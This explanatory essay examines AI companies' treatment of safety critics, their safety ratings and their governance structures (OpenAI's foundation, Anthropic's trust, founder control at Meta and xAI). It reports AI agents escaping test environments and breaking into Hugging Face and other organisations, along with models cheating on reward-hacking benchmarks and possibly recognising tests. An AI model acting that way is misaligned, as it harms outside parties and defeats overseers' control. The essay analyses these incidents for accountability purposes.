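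OpenAI's chief executive publicly adopted Wang's idea less than three weeks before the company fired her. This could mean that her views had nothing to do with the firing, or that the company found it easier to endorse her idea than to employ someone who kept asking what it had done about it. Since hundreds of her colleagues signed the same letter, her signature alone is unlikely to be why she was fired.

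The fired researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, including Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the terms fall short of the access Altman promised, and some former OpenAI safety researchers call them unacceptable. Still, OpenAI would have chosen other partners if it were trying to cut itself off from outside critics.

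The OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI, has also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led the company's research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions until 2021, and has long warned that AI could escape human control. The foundation says his judgement will strengthen the committee that oversees safety.

### Leaders who think the fears are exaggerated

Other technology leaders think the warnings are wrong. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would prevent car crashes and cure diseases, so slowing it down would lead to more deaths. This is a serious argument against delay, but the doomsday scenarios could still happen.

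Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that people project human nature onto machines, which have no drive to dominate anyone, and that engineers would not build a system they found to be unsafe. The phrase was rude, but he made a claim that others can check, so he was disputing the warning and not merely dismissing it.

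The events of 2026 count against part of LeCun's argument. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face to get information for a task they had been given. They did not need an urge to dominate to do this, and their makers had not recognised in time that they were unsafe to run. However, a break-in is far less serious than human extinction, so LeCun could still be right that AI won't cause that.

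Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for advanced AI, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said. He accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang was discrediting a critic by attributing a self-serving motive to him, while Huang himself has a financial interest in selling chips.

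Scorn of this kind is weak evidence of how a firm behaves internally. In a 2025 policy, Meta said it would stop developing any system whose risk it judged critical and could not reduce. OpenAI's leaders speak about danger far more respectfully than LeCun did, yet most of the known disputes with employees happened at OpenAI.

### Judging a dispute from outside

That last comparison is less damaging to OpenAI than it looks, because the number of public disputes partly reflects how openly people speak, as does the number of error reports on a hospital ward. A company with no safety researchers would have no record of firing them. OpenAI hired many people to work on safety, let them post their concerns online, and attracts more reporters than almost any other company.

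The people who speak out are also a self-selected group, like the whistleblowers who sue. thezvi notes that current OpenAI staff did not comment on the October firings. Employees would have reason to stay silent whether they trusted the company or feared it.

Employers usually keep personnel matters confidential, partly to protect the employee. That reason was weaker than usual in October 2026 because Balesni had publicly invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns, which the company could have done privately. OpenAI may have other reasons for silence, such as a continuing leak inquiry or the risk of a lawsuit. According to thezvi, OpenAI told Aschenbrenner very explicitly what he had done wrong, and this made the company look worse.

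Suppose an observer thinks a firing is equally likely to have been retaliatory or justified. A denial from the company should barely change that estimate. If every innocent company denies retaliation and 99% of guilty ones do too, a denial lowers the chance of retaliation from 50% to 49.7%. A refusal to give details is more informative. If, again hypothetically, 40% of innocent companies would give specific, checkable reasons but only 10% of guilty ones would, a refusal raises the chance from 50% to 60%. That is a reason for suspicion but far from proof, because lawyers advise innocent companies to keep quiet too.

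An employee who sees even a modest chance of losing a well-paid job may leave a concern for somebody else to raise, without needing proof that the company has retaliated against anyone. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to hide it, so staff can't simply trust the official account. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside auditors, but he is not a neutral witness, and nobody has surveyed those colleagues.

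If he is right, the fear could be just as strong even if OpenAI was justified in firing all three. Colleagues know that three prominent critics were fired on the same day, but they can't see the evidence. They also know that two of the three were reprimanded for contact with outsiders, but not what contact is allowed. The employees Morrison and Milliken describe drew a similar conclusion when a dissenter missed a promotion.

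OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing anything about the three researchers. It could publish rules on which channels staff may use with outside assessors and who approves the material they send. It could also let an independent reviewer read the file. Millstone's managers eventually had a board review serious discipline before it took effect. A similar reviewer at OpenAI could compare the three with colleagues who had used Signal or opened the wrong email but had never criticised the company. If those colleagues kept their jobs, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

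## Did AI companies that treat critics better have fewer safety failures?

If dismissing critics makes a company dangerous, the AI companies that treat their critics worst should have the worst safety records. A comparison of five companies is possible but can't settle the question, and the answer depends on which kind of failure is counted.

The broadest outside rating is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine AI companies, and seven outside experts graded them. The governance grade covers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and what happened to employees who spoke up. The institute also scored each whistleblowing policy out of 10.

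| Company | How leaders speak of extreme risk | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy | Known 2026 incidents of models exceeding their limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Often and forcefully | B | 5.7 | Break-ins at outside organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | Alarmed at first, calmer by 2025, in favour of slowing down by 2026 | C | 5.4 | Attack on Hugging Face; more than 80 losses of control during testing |
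| Google | The head of its AI laboratory warns often, its chief executive rarely | C− | 5.6 | None widely reported |
| Meta | Rarely and sceptically, though less so by 2026 | D+ | 4.7 | None widely reported |
| xAI | Elon Musk has warned since 2014; the company itself is mostly silent | F | 1.0 | None widely reported |

### Warnings from the top

A leader's public warnings about AI are a poor guide to a company's grades. Musk, who runs xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, according to quotations the Future of Life Institute had collected by late 2025. Yet xAI has the lowest governance grade of the five, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

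Google's leaders contradict each other about AI risk. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the world to take AI as seriously as climate change, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Sam Altman urged the Senate to license AI developers in 2023, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

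Anthropic's grades do match its warnings. Dario Amodei has also kept warning. thezvi's *AI #197* describes his second essay on pacing, from around the start of December 2026, which set out what AI legislation should contain and what Anthropic had already done without it. But the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs as well.

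### What the ratings measure

The whistleblowing scores for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are so close that their order means little, but the companies differ on specific protections. Google got full marks for protecting employees who go to the press as a last resort, and Anthropic got zero. OpenAI scored 7 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports, a large change from its old exit agreements. Meta scored zero on that point. None of the five companies promises to check for retaliation in the year after an investigation ends.

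The institute gave zero whenever it had no information, so xAI's score of 1.0 partly measures secrecy. The reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each treated employees worse than their policies would suggest. They were harshest about Meta, which had enforced an agreement barring a former employee from criticising it. The institute knew of no recent case of retaliation at Anthropic.

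The grades are judgements by experts with views of their own. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the campaign group whose lawyer received OpenAI's subpoena in 2025. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. It keeps individual grades confidential, and not every expert graded every subject, so outsiders can't tell whether she graded OpenAI's governance. The experts also stopped receiving evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the October firings.

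A narrower study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), looked only at companies' written promises. It scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve by copying existing practices.

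The study's results on independent oversight are the most relevant to leaders who dismiss critics. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic, at 75%, was the only company to describe such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many companies also wrote in their policies that they "may consider" a pause, without making clear who could insist on one.

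Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it writes down, and that low scores may be normal in a young field. Their ranking also supports the index less than it seems to, because the index's section on safety policies took its criteria from SaferAI, the nonprofit where most of Stelling's team worked.

### Everyday harms and loss of control

The index also graded companies on the harm their products already do. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI and Google a C, Meta a D− and xAI an F, which is almost the same order as the governance grades. The reviewers marked xAI down because people had used its chatbot to make sexualised images, including of minors, and Meta because of its record on children's safety.

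This is the best evidence that companies with better governance do less harm, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the same experts probably graded both subjects, and an expert who distrusts a company may mark it down on both. Second, preventing everyday harm is not the same as controlling the risk of a disaster, as was the case at BP.

Incidents in which a model escapes its operator's control are closer to the catastrophe that safety critics fear, and on these the companies rank in nearly the reverse order. In July 2026, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has since acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to California's attorney general. The company reported these cases itself, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'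 Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes, and they are not all confirmed cyberattacks.

Anthropic had similar failures. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that agents from both companies broke into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations during wrongly configured tests, and Reuters reported that it disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic therefore lost control of its models even though its leaders warn the most and it has the best record with its critics.

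Companies whose leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public have had trouble as well. The index's reviewers mention that an AI agent at Alibaba Cloud, one such company, acted without permission. They thought Alibaba handled the incident properly.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in the table with known break-ins, also have the two best governance grades. This doesn't show that good governance causes break-ins, because there would be a one in ten chance of this overlap even if grades and break-ins were unrelated.

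A supporter of Anthropic could also point out that OpenAI's known incidents were larger and more numerous, and that OpenAI has had more disputes with its critics. That fits the idea that listening to critics helps, but the comparison covers only two companies.

### Why the comparison is weak

Both companies disclosed incidents, so they may look worse than companies that stayed silent, which is the reporting paradox again. The count of 80 is especially hard to interpret because it became public through an investigation by an attorney general, who says OpenAI has refused to give him details of all the incidents it knows about. No other company's total is available for comparison.

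Candour has already counted against OpenAI in the index. It was the only company to disclose how its outside safety testing related to its own use of its models, and it revealed that outside testers had finished only after employees had been using a model widely for some time. The other companies may have done the same without saying so. The reviewers sensibly told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it starts, and the institute published that advice in the month that agents running inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face.

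Companies also test differently. To learn whether a model can hack, a company has to let it try, often without the safeguards that customers get, and the model may break out of the test. A company that never tested for hacking would have no escapes of this kind, but it wouldn't know whether its model could hack.

The number of tests matters too. In a hypothetical case, one company records 80 losses of control in 20 million agent sessions, and a smaller one records 16 in 2 million. The first has five times as many incidents but half the rate, with four per million sessions against eight.

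Giving every company's models the same tests would avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that does this, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. This is relevant to the July attack, in which the agents were seeking information for a task.

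On a cheating benchmark, OpenAI's newest model cheated least, at 0.8%, and two of Anthropic's models cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, and two of Google's stronger models did best on another test, which measured how often hidden malicious instructions could hijack a model. The cheating benchmark has only 25 scenarios, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may mean little, but the gap between those two companies and xAI is too wide to ignore.

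OpenAI's low figure comes from a model released after the attack. The company may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to recognise tests, which David Robinson warned models can do.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it. A public-interest law group had already sued over the Hugging Face attack in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), but Bonta's case also blames the company's culture. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

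Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them anyway, without proper oversight, in an environment that had known types of weaknesses. He says the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards.

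Bonta's case rests partly on OpenAI's own warnings. The company has talked about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so he argues that it can't claim to have been surprised. This is a reasonable point about foresight, but if a court treats a leader's public warnings as proof that the company knew the danger, lawyers at other companies will advise their leaders to stop giving them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He said the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more money for stopping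 misbehaviour quickly.

Anthropic's break-ins support Pusateri's point. If two companies with different reputations for listening to critics both lose control of their agents, perhaps nobody yet knows how to contain such systems reliably. But the same pattern would appear if every company were racing the others and skipping the same precautions. His reply also doesn't answer the specific allegations, because some companies could be careless even if containment is difficult for all of them.

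OpenAI has a considered argument for moving quickly. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, once compared AI safety to road safety, which society improved with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. But society learned much of what it knows about road safety from crashes. The argument also doesn't cover the models that attacked Hugging Face, because Altman and Pachocki were defending the wide distribution of AI, and those models were experimental ones inside the company.

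Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer whom OpenAI misled. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

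The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet had to prove them. By late November no court had ruled on any of them. Bonta, an elected politician arguing his own case, repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Repeating the allegation adds no evidence for it.

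### Culture or technical difficulty

The claim that culture was to blame depends mainly on whether the company ignored the warning signs or missed them. If an engineer reported in June that agents were getting out and a manager told her to carry on because of a deadline, that would be strong evidence against the culture. If the signs sat in records that no one knew how to interpret, the failure looks more like the accidents that Perrow thought no management could prevent. An intermediate possibility is that the company could have read the signs but assigned nobody to do it. That would also count against its leaders, since they decide how many people watch for trouble.

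Dated records could distinguish these cases. The useful ones would be the monitoring alerts from the weeks before the attack, what employees wrote about them, any request to delay the tests, and who answered it and why. Memories collected after the attack would be weaker evidence because hindsight would distort them.

How hard the fix was also matters. If OpenAI built its more isolated environments within a few weeks, using methods that security engineers already knew, then technical difficulty doesn't explain why it lacked them in July. If its engineers had to invent something, OpenAI's explanation looks more plausible. Even then, a company that knows it can't reliably contain a model can choose not to run it.

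Bonta says OpenAI did not follow its own rules. If the records show that it did follow them, the rules were inadequate, as the congressional staff concluded about Boeing and the 737 MAX.

A survey of employees would help too. The index's model of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If OpenAI had run one before July, and the teams that tested hacking ability had been much more afraid to raise concerns than other staff, that would suggest that fear was a cause of the attack. A survey run now could not distinguish the culture before the attack from the effects of the attack, the firings and the lawsuit.

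Some of this may come out in the OpenAI lawsuit, because each side can usually demand the other's documents before a trial. If the case settles first, the public may never see them. Because the lawsuit concerns only OpenAI, someone would also need comparable records from Anthropic to learn whether OpenAI's culture contributed to its incidents. Anthropic had similar incidents and, as far as outsiders know, treated its critics better.

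## Boards, trusts and foundations as checks on company leaders

One of the two defendants in California's lawsuit is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit meant to keep OpenAI's leaders in check. Anthropic has an independent trust for a similar purpose, while the founders of Meta and xAI control their companies themselves. Such a body's ability to restrain a leader who dismisses warnings depends on whether it can remove him, what it finds out and who can change its powers. It also helps to know whether anyone has used those powers against a chief executive who resisted.

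| | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change the arrangement | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2023 | The nonprofit's board | The same board | Yes, and the board reversed itself within days |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The company's board, whose members the foundation appoints | The foundation, within undertakings to two states | Not in public |
| Anthropic | The company's board, with four of seven members elected by the trust | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | No |
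| Meta | The board, which Mark Zuckerberg's votes elect | Zuckerberg | Shareholders have tried to end his control and lost |
| xAI | The board of its parent, SpaceX, which Elon Musk's votes elect | Musk | No |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and neither investors nor staff had a vote. Altman presented this as a safeguard. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he told an interviewer in June 2023.

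That November the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and two technology entrepreneurs, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, heard only minutes before the public did.
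- Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return and the board discussed it with him. On Sunday night it instead chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
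- Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, and the board could not force the staff to stay or Microsoft to keep providing access. In Hirschman's terms, exit and voice worked together here. The employees had no vote, but they had influence because they could all leave at once for jobs Microsoft had offered them.

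The employees who signed the letter had several reasons to want Altman back. Many admired him, and the board had not told them what he had done. They were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Still, some of them had doubts about him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed the letter, although Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites reporting that she told staff that year that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

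Even a board that cared only about the nonprofit's mission had a reason to give way. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, Toner had said during the dispute that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with the mission. She later explained that an OpenAI lawyer had been trying to intimidate the board. Her remark may have been right in principle, but the staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule them.

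#### What the board knew

Toner later said that Altman had made the board's job difficult for years by withholding information and sometimes lying. She said in an interview covered by Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, that the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. The ChatGPT episode is less damning than it sounds, since OpenAI had expected little of the product and built it on a model that was already available.

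According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval. OpenAI's directors reportedly heard about this from an employee, not from Altman.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the reason was a breakdown in trust, not product safety. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that Toner and McCauley complained about this. Toner agrees, however, that the reason was trust and not AI safety.

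The crisis matters for safety even though the board was not trying to stop a dangerous product, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether he is handling a risk well. The board also had very little evidence to show anyone else. If it had published specific examples on the Friday, some of the staff might have hesitated before signing.

### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

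OpenAI later planned to release its business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have challenged the change because they supervise charities. They let it proceed in return for 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring closely. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Under the agreements:

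- Only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.
- In decisions about safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
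- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

This is an improvement on 2023, when the board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive. The committee can now stop one model without removing anyone from their job, which gives staff and investors much less reason to revolt.

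The people who hold these powers are a weaker point, because most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreement offers more protection than earlier proposals but says of directors who serve on both boards that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Stokel-Walker (2026), who quotes her in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. His arrival seems to have met the requirement for a second separate director about a month before the deadline.

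The foundation also has money at stake. It owns about 26% of the company, a share worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Delaying a product could reduce the money the foundation has for charitable work. The ban on considering shareholders' profits is supposed to keep this from influencing directors, but nobody can tell whether a director is thinking about profits.

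The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit overruled the chief executive in November 2023, but they lost the dispute, and their successors know that. A critic named Weissman overlooked this episode when telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

#### How the committee finds out

Kolter can attend OpenAI's board meetings and see the safety information that the board receives. If managers withhold something from the board, as Toner says they did in her time, he may not see it either. Under the company's rules, an internal group assesses each model and makes a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of a problem and then step in.

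The public does not know whether the committee has ever blocked a release that Altman wanted. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, but the company's managers may have already decided to do so without the committee having to overrule them. The power to halt releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing, but the committee can also require changes to safety procedures.

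Changing the arrangement is harder than it was in 2023 because OpenAI would have to deal with the two attorneys general, but they could agree to loosen it. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to, if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI has ruled out listing in 2026, citing safety, according to TheWrap.

### Anthropic's trust

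Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its prospectus describes an unusual division of votes. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* sets out its five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
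| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost no votes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that the trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026.

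The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board would then have to vote. If the three directors elected by the founders supported Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him.

Suppose he had done something serious enough that each independent-minded director was 80% likely to vote for his removal, and that they decided separately. Seven such directors would produce the four votes needed about 97% of the time. With only four, all of them must agree, and the chance falls to 41%. Real directors talk to each other, and a strong case might persuade all four together, but the trust still has only the narrowest possible majority.

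Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could also end the trust, according to Fortune. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees' say on such matters depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

In November 2023, OpenAI's founders and staff defeated its board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, a similar coalition could overrule the trustees by vote. Anthropic could reply that a vote is better than a threat of mass resignation, and that someone should be able to stop trustees who behave foolishly. Employees who have promised their shares to charity also have less to gain personally from a rash release. But if the trustees ever confronted a popular chief executive, the people most likely to side with him would have the power to overrule them.

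Cloud providers could also influence company leaders. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are each worth more than $100 billion and carry no votes, but Anthropic has agreed to buy more than $100 billion of computing from each company. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either.

#### What the overseers are told, and who they are

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. They may oversee well, but they will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what test results mean.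 thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the original trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the committee that nominates its directors does not have to be independent. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee.

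The founders' control will eventually end, though that may be many years away. If fewer than three of them remain in their voting company for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The trust would then be much stronger.

Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column, complains that public shareholders will have no voice and must have faith in the founders. This may be good for safety, since shareholders who can't vote can't force the company to hurry. But the company's spending commitments also put pressure on it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due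 within 12 months. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, so it could afford a short pause, but a long one would be harder to afford, whoever held the votes.

Anthropic, worth more than a trillion dollars, told investors in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. This is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

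### Promises a company can withdraw

Anthropic's best-known restraint was a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and withdrew that promise. It no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

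Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that it would help nobody if the company stopped training models while its rivals raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards without government help. In place of the promise, it would publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

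The point about rivals is serious, and openly changing a rule is better than quietly breaking it. But competition was foreseeable, since Anthropic's founders had themselves left one AI company to start another. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind and stopping is expensive, so a promise that lapses in those conditions restrains the company mainly when there is little need for it.

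The policy then in force let the board change the rules after consulting the trust, so the trustees had no veto. Their appointees also remained a minority on the board for another seven weeks. Hawley's test of trustworthiness was whether one keeps one's commitments, but passing it proves little about a company that can rewrite a commitment before it has to keep it.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. His statement, printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, makes no exception for competitors. That sounds stronger than the prospectus, which thezvi reads as meaning that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Perhaps Amodei meant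 to go further. He did not say who would decide when the company was confident enough, or who could object.

OpenAI can't withdraw its commitments to the attorneys general by editing a document on its website. But those commitments cover less, because they don't require it to pause in any particular circumstances.

### When the founder controls the board

Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman of Meta. He owns about an eighth of the company, but his special shares carry ten votes each and give him about 61% of the votes. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and his votes alone have been enough to defeat the proposal.

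Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which absorbed it in 2026 and then sold shares to the public. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Public benefit status is therefore a weak restraint on an owner with enough votes to remove it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, groups Anthropic's founders with Zuckerberg and Musk, but the resemblance is partial. Zuckerberg and Musk can each choose a whole board, while Anthropic's founders choose three of seven directors. Each continuing founder also has one vote on how to use the founders' joint share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so the Amodeis can't outvote the other five.

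A founder whom nobody can dismiss can refuse a profitable but dangerous product without fearing for his job, which a hired chief executive may not dare to do. This is a reasonable argument for founder control if the founder takes the danger seriously. If he doesn't, anyone whose warning fails to persuade him has nobody else inside the company to appeal to.

In November 2026, three years after the vote to dismiss Altman, Toner argued that no plan should rest on trusting one person. Her point applies to leaders who welcome critics as much as to those who reject them, since a conscientious founder can change his mind, fall ill or sell. Altman had said much the same about himself before his dismissal, so leaders can sincerely accept the principle and still end up with more power than the people meant to check them. Spreading power among seven founders is somewhat better than leaving it with one,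 but people who chose each other and have worked together for years are likely to make the same mistakes.

### The directors' duty to monitor

Directors also have legal duties, even when a founder elected them. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. In the Caremark case of 1996, a judge held that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about wrongdoing reaches them. He added that a claim for breaching this duty might be the hardest in company law to win. A later ruling confirmed that shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by setting up no reporting system at all or by knowingly ignoring the one they had.

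For two decades these suits nearly always failed, but in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed in Marchand v. Barnhill. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, from Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes, which recorded no regular discussion of food safety, although managers had received reports of listeria in the factories. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the board itself had to make some effort to monitor it.

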